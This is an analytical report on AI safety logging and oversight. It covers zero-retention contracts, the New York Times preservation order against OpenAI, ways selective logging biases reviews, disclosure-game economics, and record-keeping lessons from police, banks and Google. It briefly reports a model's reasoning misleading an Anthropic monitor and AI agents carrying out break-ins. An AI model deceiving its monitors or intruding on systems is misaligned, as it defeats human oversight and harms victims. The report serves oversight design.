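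Both schemes should work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank employee's stolen password, the bank has good reason to read the alert and hand over the evidence. They work much less well when the customer misuses the model, because the customer then holds the evidence against itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and some well-meaning customers will do this badly. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) says that OpenAI's system detects misuse but doesn't produce a forensic record. OpenAI does at least learn the type of activity and can cut the customer off.

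An obvious fix would be a contract term that bars the customer from deleting flagged material and lets an independent reviewer read it after a serious alert. Neither company's announcement includes such a term. OpenAI's customers can choose to share information, but that helps little when the customer is the one under suspicion.

### The New York Times preservation order

The best-known attempt to make an AI company keep more logs than it wanted to came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. In January 2025, news publishers complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting some of ChatGPT's output logs, which they wanted as evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI was reluctant,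 citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

When the publishers asked again, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would preserve the deleted chats without an order. On May 13, 2025, Wang (2025) directed the company in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

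According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as ordinary API customers. It excluded ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT Enterprise, and the court confirmed the Enterprise exclusion at a hearing on May 27. API customers with zero retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. A person with a free account could no longer have a chat erased, but the order changed nothing for a bank with an Enterprise or zero-retention contract. Which evidence would exist therefore depended on contracts made before the judge considered the question.

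In its formal objection of June 3, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified it. OpenAI also complained of the engineering work involved and of a conflict with the GDPR. The magistrate judge had already declined to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein later declined to overrule her, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Stein answered that OpenAI's terms of service let it preserve data for legal requirements, according to Dataconomy's *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (2025). That may satisfy an American court but probably not a European regulator, since a company can't use its own terms to opt out of the GDPR.

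The two sides agreed to end the duty as of September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. Under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, many of them small news sites. In October OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the remaining data, and that it would not be giving the data to the newspapers "at this time".

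Safety reviewers can learn more from the later dispute over a sample of chats. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of chat logs in the normal course of business, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The publishers wanted 20 million of them, with identifying details removed, to study how ChatGPT drew on news articles and how often it invented material and attributed it to a newspaper. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a month later she declined to reconsider. Her reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), was that OpenAI hadn't shown any risk to users once it had de-identified the chats and a protective order restricted their use. Stein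 upheld her rulings on January 5, 2026, finding them neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

OpenAI's rejected search would have given the publishers relevant chats selected by their opponent, with no total to compare them with. If the 20 million chats are a random sample, something that happens in one chat in a million should appear in the sample about 20 times. A safety reviewer could ask for the same arrangement, and the privacy argument against it would be no stronger than it was in this case.

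The magistrate judge went further in March 2026 and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she put off deciding whether to sanction the company.

### Reviewing conversations with less exposure

Companies can limit what reviewers see in several ways while keeping at least part of the record. To compare them, suppose a thief with two stolen bank logins splits an attack into sixty harmless-looking requests over three weeks.

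In a pseudonymised log, codes replace names and account numbers, and someone else keeps the list that matches them. The EDPB adopted guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025 and, according to Europrivacy, regards it as a safeguard that may be appropriate and effective. The log remains personal data under the GDPR because the list can reverse the codes. A reviewer can still follow each login's requests but may not notice that two logins are related. If the codes change daily, the reviewer can't connect a login's requests from one day to the next. Software that blanks out names in the text can also hide whether an agent emailed a file to the right person.

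Separate custody of the encryption keys preserves the full text, but the reviewer can't read it if the keyholder refuses to cooperate or destroys the key. That is a good reason to give a spare key to a third party when the customer is also the one under suspicion. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, explores confidential computing, in which software processes the data inside protected hardware that the machine's operator can't look into. Outsiders can verify which software is running there. Tetali names appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. Incidents are a serious one because that is when a person most needs to read the text.

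Tiered retention keeps everything for a short time and suspicious material for longer. Once the short period ends, a reviewer cannot find anything that wasn't considered suspicious at the time. If the filter flagged none of the sixty requests the thief made over three weeks, and the bank discovered the theft on day 45, a 30-day store would contain only the requests from the third week.

With automated summaries, a model reads each conversation, stores a label or a few sentences, and deletes the text before any human sees it. Reviewers can then learn only what the designers thought to ask about, and they can't check whether the model understood the conversation. Mythos 5's reasoning misled an Anthropic monitor, for example. If that monitor had stored only a summary, it might have recorded a real break-in as a practice exercise, and nobody could have corrected the record later.

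Metadata alone can reveal a login from an unusual country at three in the morning, or hundreds of requests of nearly the same length, but it doesn't show what the user asked for or received. It does provide a count of interactions, which auditors need to notice gaps and which reveals very little about anyone. Even under a zero retention contract, the provider should therefore keep at least that count.

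All of these methods assume that a provider handles the conversation. If someone runs a downloaded open model such as gpt-oss on their own hardware, the provider has no record, and only the user's own software can log the conversation. This may be the best way for a doctor or a lawyer to keep a conversation confidential. It also makes provider logging less effective against determined attackers, who can switch to a downloaded model if it is good enough for their purposes.

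### The case against keeping so much

Critics of wide recording can cite the New York Times order as proof that a promise to delete doesn't bind a court. OpenAI had told users that it would normally erase deleted chats within 30 days, and the two-page order suspended that promise for months. Police can also seek stored records, and some would want logs of people's questions about abortion, immigration or drug use, which a company couldn't hand over if it had never stored them.

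The court in the same case partly addressed this concern by requiring de-identification and a protective order before the publishers could see the sample. But a judge set those limits for one lawsuit, and another judge may set different ones. It would be better for a recording law itself to restrict the use of safety logs, as US law does with cockpit recordings.

Stored logs can also leak, and a longer retention period makes a leak worse. If a service handles a million conversations a day, a thief could take 30 million under a 30-day rule and about 180 million under a six-month rule. Separate keys and pseudonyms make stolen data less useful, but no safeguard can make a leaked medical conversation private again. Defenders of recording reply that providers already store most of this material, which is true of ordinary ChatGPT and Claude accounts, where chats normally stay until the user deletes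 them. For customers with zero retention, however, a recording duty would create a store that didn't exist before.

Some people would also stop asking sensitive questions. A woman with an abusive partner might avoid a chatbot if she knew that a stranger could read the conversation, and no log would show that she had gone without help. The number of people who would react this way is hard to estimate, since many already use services that keep their chats, perhaps without knowing it. Clear notice and a short retention period would reduce the harm. For conversations about health or personal safety, an exception for users who object is probably justified, even though reviewers would lose those records.

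Privacy and confidentiality are not good reasons to leave evaluations, training runs or most internal use unrecorded. In Anthropic's break-ins, for example, no customer had given the Claude models confidential information. The difficult cases are banks and hospitals that let the most capable agents work on their files under zero retention. An agent could do serious damage there, the files are confidential, and often only the customer can keep a full record. The least bad compromise is probably to require these customers to keep sealed logs for at least six months, with a spare key held outside the organization. They would have to pay for the storage and accept some risk of theft, but the provider would still never see their files.

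## How does selective logging arise, and how does it mislead a review?

A company's log can be misleading even if the company never invokes an exception. An interaction can go missing at any of six points before it reaches the reviewer, and at each point the cause may be innocent or self-interested.

| Point of loss | An innocent cause | A self-interested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic bypasses the logged route | An engineer uses a test account because the approved route is slow | A team picks an unlogged account for work that could delay a launch |
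| Logging is off | A new service starts with logging off, and nobody changes the setting | A manager turns it off before a test that may go badly |
| The logger keeps only a sample | Keeping one run in ten saves money | The company samples most thinly where it expects trouble |
| The logger truncates an entry | A size limit cuts off long transcripts | The company learns what the limit cuts off and leaves it in place |
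| The company deletes early | A privacy officer applies a 30-day limit | Management shortens the period once it suspects a problem |
| The company chooses what to hand over | A search misses a folder, as happened with Anthropic's January transcripts | Staff search only where they expect clean results |

Innocent causes of selective logging can mislead a review as much as deliberate ones, because several of them are more likely to remove records of harmful interactions. For example, an agent that spends nine hours breaking into a server leaves a much longer transcript than one that summarises a memo, so a size limit is more likely to cut off the record of the break-in.

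Gaps of this kind are probably common. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing or detached logs as a structural feature of realistic deployments. One task may pass through agents at three firms, each with its own settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes deployers responsible for configuring logs. It makes whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that passes work between agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent across organisations. Only these parties have the necessary access, but a reviewer may also be investigating them. Lost records are also hard to reconstruct. *Auditable Agents* tested a method for identifying which agent wrote each passage after the identity labels had been lost. The method identified the correct agent for only about 22% to 24% of passages, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives tested.

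A log can also contain an entry for every run but lack the details a review needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not who authorised the recipient or whether the message contained private data. The engineer who left out those fields may have been following good advice, since *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends balancing completeness against data minimisation. It adds that this balance needs to be specified further for logs that several organisations must piece together.

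Small differences in the chance of getting past each point compound. If 99% of harmless interactions and 82% of harmful ones get past each of the six points, about 94% of the harmless ones reach the reviewer (0.99⁶), but only about 30% of the harmful ones do (0.82⁶).

### Who gains from a thinner log

Logs can become evidence against the company that keeps them. Suppose an agent copies a customer's passwords, and a filter flags the run but nobody reads the flag. If the customer sues, the transcript and the flag help prove that the company could have known. A log would help the company if its agent had behaved well, so a company has a reason to keep good logs if it trusts its agents and to keep less if it doubts them. As a result, companies with riskier agents may keep less complete logs.

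The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to keep fewer logs. In the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial (called discovery), and OpenAI had to produce millions of chats for news publishers this way. Courts can sanction a company for destroying logs once a dispute is in sight, but routinely deleting everything after 30 days is much safer legally if the routine began before anyone expected a lawsuit. A lawyer who recommends this isn't hiding any particular incident, but the routine will destroy evidence of incidents that nobody has noticed yet.

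Storage cost matters less, at least for a frontier developer. But logs of the longest runs cost the most to keep, so they are an obvious place to save money.

Reporting duties mainly affect whether a company reads its logs. California's 15-day deadline, for example, starts the day the developer discovers an incident. A company can keep complete logs and have nothing to report if it never searches them. Searching them carefully exposes it to deadlines, official questions and bad press.

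### A log with 95% coverage and most of the harm missing

Suppose a service handles one million interactions in a month, and 200 of them are harmful. The company logs 95% of the harmless interactions and 30% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmless | Harmful | Total | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 999,800 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| Logged | 949,810 | 60 | 949,870 | 0.006% |
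| Missing | 49,990 | 140 | 50,130 | 0.28% |

The log covers 95% of interactions but contains only 60 of the 200 harmful ones, so harm looks about three times rarer than it is. Dividing 60 by 0.95 to correct for the missing 5% gives only 63. This correction fails because the missing interactions are about 44 times as likely to be harmful as the logged ones, which a reviewer can't discover from the log.

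The coverage figure doesn't help because harmful interactions are so rare. If the company had logged all 200 harmful interactions, coverage would be 95.00%, and if it had logged none of them, 94.98%. Coverage therefore measures almost entirely how well the company logs harmless interactions. In this example, even a company with 99.98% coverage could have missed every harmful interaction.

The gap also makes a reviewer more likely to find no harmful cases. The chance of finding none would be about 14% in a random sample of 10,000 from all interactions, but it is about 53% in a sample of the same size from the logged ones.

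A much smaller log could give a better estimate. If the company kept a random 10% of all interactions, the log would contain about 20 harmful ones, usually between 12 and 29. The reviewer could multiply by ten to get an estimate, usually between roughly 120 and 290, which includes the true number. This works because the reviewer knows the sampling rate and it is the same for harmful and harmless interactions. The larger log is still better for finding and fixing individual incidents because it contains 60 of them.

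### What clean logs can rule out

A reviewer who knows the coverage can work out how wrong the log might be without guessing why interactions are missing. Let *c* be the coverage, meaning the share of all interactions that were logged, and let *p* be the harmful share of logged interactions. If none of the missing interactions are harmful, the harmful share of all interactions is *cp*. If all of them are, it is *cp* + (1 − *c*). The true share must lie between these two values.

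In the example, the limits are 0.006% and 5.02%, or 60 and 50,190 harmful interactions. The true number, 200, is inside the range, but the range is too wide to support most decisions.

The range of possible harmful shares is always 1 − *c* wide, where *c* is the share of interactions logged, so reading more logs doesn't narrow it. Suppose a company logs 99% of its interactions and all the logs are clean. The true harmful share could be anything from zero to 1%, or up to 10,000 harmful interactions in a million. With ten million interactions and the same coverage, the upper limit is still 1%. A reviewer would need coverage above 99.98% to rule out a harmful share of 0.02% from clean logs alone.

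The missing interactions are unlikely to all be harmful, so a reviewer can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that they are at most ten times as likely to be harmful as logged ones. In the example, this would put the upper limit at about 92 cases, which is too low because the real ratio is 44. If the logs contain no harmful interactions, the same assumption implies that the missing ones contain none either, since ten times zero is zero. A reviewer therefore needs separate evidence for any assumption about what is missing, such as a server alert showing that the gap came from an outage that affected everyone.

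*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by logic instead of percentages. If a company leaves a forbidden action out of its log, the remaining entries are the same as if the action had never happened, so they can't show whether the company followed the rules. One authenticated forbidden action, together with a complete record of what the agent had permission to do, is enough to disprove a claim of compliance. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

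### When silence counts as evidence

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the related problem of what a buyer should conclude when a seller keeps quiet about a product. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and the buyers know that the seller knows. The seller can stay silent but can't get away with lying, because buyers can count the apples afterwards.

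A seller with a full box of 100 apples will say so, since that brings the highest price. Once buyers expect this, they conclude that a silent seller has at most 99. A seller with 99 then gains by speaking up, so buyers conclude that the remaining silent sellers have at most 98. This continues until buyers assume that a silent seller's box is empty, and sellers disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling.

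Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot falsify it. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

The argument works for logs when everyone knows that a transcript of a run exists. If the company won't produce it, a reviewer can assume the worst, so the company does better by handing it over. But Milgrom notes that his result depends on buyers being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Reviewers of AI logs are normally in the case he mentions but doesn't explore, where buyers can't verify how many pieces of data the salesman has.

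Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of items, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs, 500 of them harmful, and a reviewer has time for 300. If the company picks the 300, it can choose only harmless ones, whereas a random 300 would contain about 15 harmful runs. A reviewer who treats the company's selection as typical would then underestimate how many runs are harmful. Milgrom's buyer avoids this mistake because he assumes that the items he didn't see are no better than the worst one he saw.

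A few bad entries in a selection of logs don't prove that the selection is honest. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a sender can hand over the most recent evidence and conceal everything before it. The sender still reveals some unfavourable items because they fall within the period that makes the best overall impression. Similarly, a company that hands over six months of logs containing two embarrassing incidents may have worse ones from the previous year.

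### When the record may not exist

The apple argument fails if the seller might not know what is in the box. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings if released. His explanation is that a manager may not have the information and, if he doesn't, can't prove it. Investors can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news, so they value both firms' shares the same.

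To apply this to AI logs, suppose many companies have each run a safety test. The quality of each company's system is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each company has a record that reveals this quality with probability *q*, and otherwise has no record. Regulators and customers judge a company by its record if it discloses one, and otherwise by the average quality of all companies that disclose nothing.

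A company with a record will disclose it if its quality is above that average. Call the cut-off *t*. Two groups stay silent:

- companies without a record, a share 1 − *q* of the total, with an average quality of 1/2;
- companies with a record below *t*, a share *qt* of the total, with an average quality of *t*/2.

At the cut-off, a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so *t* must equal the average quality of the silent companies:

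*t* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

Multiplying out gives *qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0. The positive solution is *t* = *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *q*. The share of all companies that stay silent is *s*, and a fraction 1 − *s* of those silent companies are hiding a record.

| Chance that a record exists (*q*) | Cut-off (*t*) | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies hiding a record |
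|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | None | None |

The row for 99% is the most surprising. Of 1,000 companies, only 10 have no record, but 100 stay silent, because another 90 have poor results and can pass as companies without records. A 1% chance that a company has no record is enough to keep the worst 9% of records undisclosed.

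More recent models keep the basic pattern. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), silence looks worse when the sender is more likely to have information, as long as the cut-off stays the same. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) still finds a single cut-off when readers interpret disclosures imperfectly, and senders disclose more as the noise increases. That may be relevant to logs, since reviewers increasingly rely on AI analysis that makes mistakes.

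A recording duty raises *q*, and everyone knows that *q* is high as a result. If every company has to log every test, a company that says "we have no record" is admitting a breach rather than giving an ordinary excuse. This is probably the duty's largest benefit, and it doesn't require anyone to read most of the logs.

If nobody checks exceptions, companies can use the excuse again. Suppose a law requires companies to record all tests but excuses technical failures, and 100 of 1,000 companies actually have one. Without checks, *q* is effectively 90%, and 316 companies will claim a failure, 216 of them falsely. If the 100 can prove their failures with exception entries that match someone else's monitoring alerts, any company that stays silent without proof must be hiding something, and the apple argument works again.

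The models also depend on someone responding when information is withheld. Grossman's buyers pay less, but a regulator may have no power to penalise an operator for a missing transcript. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the operator gives the regulator that power.

Outside news can sometimes expose a hidden record. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) suggests that if investors learn bad news on their own and managers then reveal that it isn't as bad as feared, the managers must have been withholding information. A reviewer should be more careful with this inference, because a company that produces reassuring transcripts the day after a victim complains may have been hiding them or may have only just looked for them.

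If legislators punish concealment heavily instead of checking for it, the form of the penalty matters. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that sellers disclose less often as the damages for withholding increase. Dye's 2015 draft shows the mechanism more clearly. In it, the seller pays the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment. Buyers expect this compensation, so they pay more to a silent seller, which makes silence more attractive. A fixed fine for each missing record, paid to a regulator, should work better because it doesn't compensate the people who are judging the silence.

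### Penalties that discourage looking

The best argument against using logs harshly is that companies will stop searching them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that doesn't know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. Consumers pay less for a product they believe is dangerous.

To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose the product is equally likely to be safe or risky. The firm earns $100 million if consumers learn the product is safe and $20 million if they learn it is risky.

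If the law requires the firm to disclose whatever it finds, consumers take silence to mean that it hasn't looked. They assume the product is average, and the firm earns, say, $55 million. If it looks, it expects to earn $60 million, so it would pay at most $5 million to look.

If disclosure is voluntary, consumers suspect silent firms, and a silent firm earns only $45 million. A firm that investigates can announce good results and hide bad ones, which raises its expected earnings to $72.5 million, so it would pay up to $27.5 million to investigate. If investigating costs $10 million, the firm does it only when it can hide a bad result.

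Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Their argument for voluntary disclosure applies less well to a safety review. In their model, society gains when companies investigate more because consumers hear more good news, but the bad news stays hidden, and a safety review needs the bad news most. A company that investigated privately could still fix the problems it found, a benefit the model leaves out, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so.

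Related work doesn't settle the matter. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners already know more than buyers before investigating. AI developers are usually in that position. These are theoretical results about sales, so they give reason to take the worry seriously but can't show how large the effect would be for AI logs.

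One remedy is to require companies to look for problems. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules already do this in a limited way. Bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not how toxic the smoke is. A law could similarly require a developer to do a monthly search of all its runs made with safeguards off. But as the examples show, a company can comply with such a rule by searching only for what it names.

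Polinsky and Shavell also consider strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Consumers are then always compensated, so in their model it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. That result would be harder to rely on with AI agents, because victims can claim compensation only if they know they were harmed and who caused it, and some victims of the 2026 break-ins hadn't noticed anything.

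A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes the penalty if a company finds an incident in its own logs and reports it promptly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's logs contain an incident, and a $50,000 search would certainly find it. Reporting the incident would cost the company $5 million in penalties and lost business, compared with $10 million if outsiders discovered it first.

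Searching then has an expected cost of $550,000. Not searching has an expected cost of $1 million multiplied by the chance that outsiders would discover an incident. Leaving aside the benefit of fixing the fault, the company should search only if that chance is above 55%. If a safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting to $500,000, the threshold falls to 10%. Doubling both penalties would only lower it from 55% to 52.5%. How much less the company pays for coming forward than for being caught matters most.

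A safe harbour may let a careless company off lightly, and victims may reasonably object. It could protect companies only from fines, leaving victims free to claim compensation, although fear of those claims would still discourage some searching. Restrictions on how records can be used, like those that stop the FAA from using pilots' own cockpit recordings to punish them, are a similar compromise.

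The protection should also apply only to what a log reveals, not to a missing log. If the penalty for a missing transcript is larger than the penalty for a bad one that the company reports, the company has a reason to record a risky run even when it fears the result. If the missing transcript carried the smaller penalty, the company could reduce its penalty by switching off logging.

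## What happened in other industries where people controlled their own recording?

Police officers, bankers, Google employees and two companies that build automated cars have controlled records that someone else later needed. Their cases provide some evidence on four remedies: starting recording automatically, fining gaps, letting juries assume the worst about missing records, and keeping copies outside the company's control. The evidence is uneven, and in several cases nobody knows what was in the missing records.

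### Police cameras with and without a choice

Police departments bought body cameras partly because they hoped officers would use less force if they knew someone might watch the footage. Ten randomised trials tested this in eight departments, covering 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) analysed the results in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*.

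Each week, the researchers randomly chose which shifts would have cameras. On camera shifts, officers had to record every encounter with the public, starting as soon as they got out of their vehicle, and tell people they were being recorded. They could switch the camera off only in kinds of cases agreed beforehand, such as serious sexual violence or meetings with informants.

On average, the cameras had no effect on force. But many departments let officers decide when to record despite the protocol, and the results differed sharply between sites:

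| Who decided when to record | Sites | Officers | Shifts | Force on camera shifts compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol | 3 | 160 | 1,002 | 37% lower |
| Officers, on camera shifts only | 3 | 315 | 1,743 | 71% higher |
| Officers, on all shifts | 4 | 1,647 | 2,170 | No effect |

This supports automatic recording only weakly. The researchers randomised shifts within each site but did not randomly assign sites to strict or loose recording. Departments that followed the protocol may also have supervised their officers more closely. The 37% fall comes from only 160 officers, and two of the three sites had 45 between them. On the study's standardised scale, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a fifth of the estimated fall to nearly twice it.

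The 71% rise is harder to explain. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers switched their cameras on when an encounter was already turning violent, or that switching one on in a tense moment made the suspect more aggressive. The second explanation could account for the rise on its own, but the first could not, because the researchers counted force on a camera shift whether or not anyone filmed it. The figures come from officers' own reports, so part of the rise may also reflect fuller reporting when footage might exist, although the researchers assumed that reporting errors were similar with and without cameras.

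Later results are mixed. A systematic review, *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, also finds clearer falls in force where officers complied with the recording rules. But in 45% of the studies, the reviewers couldn't tell how well officers had complied, and they warn that the pattern may reflect how researchers reported their studies. Another review, *What evidence supports the use of Body Worn Cameras*, lists four studies with significant falls in force and one with a small but significant rise after officers activated their cameras. In Washington, DC, a randomised trial with more than 2,000 officers (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) detected no effect.

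These trials measured how officers behaved, but a safety reviewer would first want to know how many of the important events were recorded. Denver's Office of the Independent Monitor, which oversees the city's police, examined this in a six-month camera trial in 2014 and found that the cameras had captured only about one in four uses of force in the test district. Some officers hadn't switched their cameras on, while sergeants and officers doing off-duty work had no cameras. An audit that covered only officers with cameras would have missed the sergeants and off-duty officers, much as an audit of a company's approved AI tools would miss work done on other accounts.

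Ariel and colleagues used a simpler check, treating a camera shift with no footage as a breach of the protocol. This identifies an officer who left the camera at the station, but not one who filmed only one encounter out of ten. A company that checks only whether each team has produced some logs has the same problem.

Ariel and colleagues recommend keeping cameras on for the whole shift. Some newer cameras start recording automatically when an officer draws a weapon or turns on the emergency lights. This takes the decision away from the officer, but it ties recording to the few events the designers anticipated. If a harness logs every run from the first prompt, nobody has to predict which runs will matter.

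### Bankers on private phones

US brokers have to keep their business communications for at least three years. Firms archived email and messages on their own systems, but employees could avoid the archive by using a private phone. JPMorgan's securities arm admitted in December 2021 that staff had done this from at least 2018 to 2020, using WhatsApp, text messages and personal email. Those staff included senior people who were supposed to enforce the rule. The firm had kept none of the messages, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said this had probably deprived it of evidence in other investigations.

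JPMorgan paid $200 million to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. In 2022, according to Finance Magnates, 16 firms paid a further $1.1 billion, and several large banks paid $125 million each. iPlum, which sells message archiving, reports in its blog post *After $2.3 Billion in Off-Channel Penalties, Has SEC Enforcement Changed Direction?* that the SEC counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties from fiscal year 2022 onward, an average of about $24 million per action. Finance Magnates puts the total for both agencies at "over $2 billion", which must be low if the SEC's count is right.

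These are large sums for a record-keeping offence, but not for the biggest banks. JPMorgan's fine was about 0.4% of its 2021 profit of roughly $48 billion. The SEC also reduced penalties for firms that reported themselves. Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* lists six factors the agency considered, of which self-reporting mattered most. In September 2024, the investment bank Qatalyst Partners paid no penalty after reporting itself. This treatment is close to the safe harbour that would give AI companies a reason to search their own logs.

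The main criticism of the campaign is that it punished firms for something they couldn't fully prevent. In September 2024, two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to one of the cases, arguing that firms didn't seem to have "an achievable path to compliance" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026)). A bank with 50,000 employees can ban business messages on private phones, but it can't read those phones, and a few people will always break the rule. The criticism therefore has some force, though less when senior managers are breaking the rule themselves.

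The critics now run the SEC. The last round of penalties, from $600,000 to $12 million per firm, came in January 2025, and the agency had brought no similar cases by March 2026. That month, Uyeda told investment advisers that the SEC would no longer prioritise cases about off-channel messages alone (Nicodemus, 2026). In May, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the campaign "exactly how regulators should not act" (The Bond Buyer, *SEC's Atkins criticizes off-channel comms enforcement*, 2026).

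But the record-keeping rule hasn't changed. The SEC has refused to soften its earlier settlements, even though firms that settled later got better terms (Holland & Knight, 2025). FINRA still pursues individuals. MirrorWeb's *Off-Channel Enforcement* (2026), another vendor's blog post, mentions a Wells Fargo broker whom FINRA fined and suspended for sending off-channel texts and then deleting them.

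It is hard to say whether the fines worked. *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025) reports that experts think firms improved their record-keeping and still feel pressure to comply. That is plausible, but it is opinion, and there seems to be no public estimate of how many business messages bypassed the archives before and after the fines. One would be hard to make because the messages are missing. The next few years may provide a rough test, since firms now have the same duty with much less risk of a large federal fine.

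The SEC has also lost records of its own. In 2025 its inspector general found that avoidable technical errors had erased almost a year of text messages from the phone of Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency during most of the campaign.

### Google's disappearing chats

In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, including employees' messages. Google's internal chat system deleted many conversations after 24 hours by default, a setting that ABA Journal traces to 2008. Google kept that default during litigation. It told employees who had to preserve evidence that they should turn on chat history when they discussed something relevant.

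The employees who wrote the messages therefore had to decide, often mid-conversation, whether to save something that might hurt their employer. The evidence was gone by the next day whether they forgot the setting or wanted to hide what they wrote.

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020 over the rules of its app store. After hearing witnesses on the missing chats, Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant business communications. His later *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024) describes "even more troubling" trial evidence that employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed legal privilege to keep communications secret. People throughout the company also understood that they should discuss sensitive topics in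 ways that avoided preservation.

Donato told the jury that it "may infer that the deleted messages were unfavourable to Google", according to Lewis Silkin's *It's not all fun and games between Epic Games and Google* (2024). Lawyers call this an adverse inference. It puts a party that destroyed evidence in much the same position as the silent seller in the disclosure models. The jury unanimously found for Epic in December 2023, but it had also heard 45 witnesses and seen more than 300 documents, so we can't isolate the effect of the inference.

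Google avoided an adverse inference in two US Justice Department cases. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search but declined to punish it for the missing chats. He said Google had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", and warned that a company that leaves its employees to identify and preserve evidence "does so at its own peril" (Scarcella, Reuters). In the 2025 advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", but she saw no need for an adverse inference because she had found Google liable on the available evidence (Tech Policy Press, *Key Excerpts*).

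An adverse inference therefore adds little when the other evidence is strong, and it has no effect unless someone sues. US federal rules also reserve it for cases where a party lost electronic records intending to deprive the other side of them. A company that lost records through a careless default could avoid it by showing that it had no such intent. For AI logs, a rule that puts the burden of proof on the operator would cover more cases, because the reviewer wouldn't have to prove motive.

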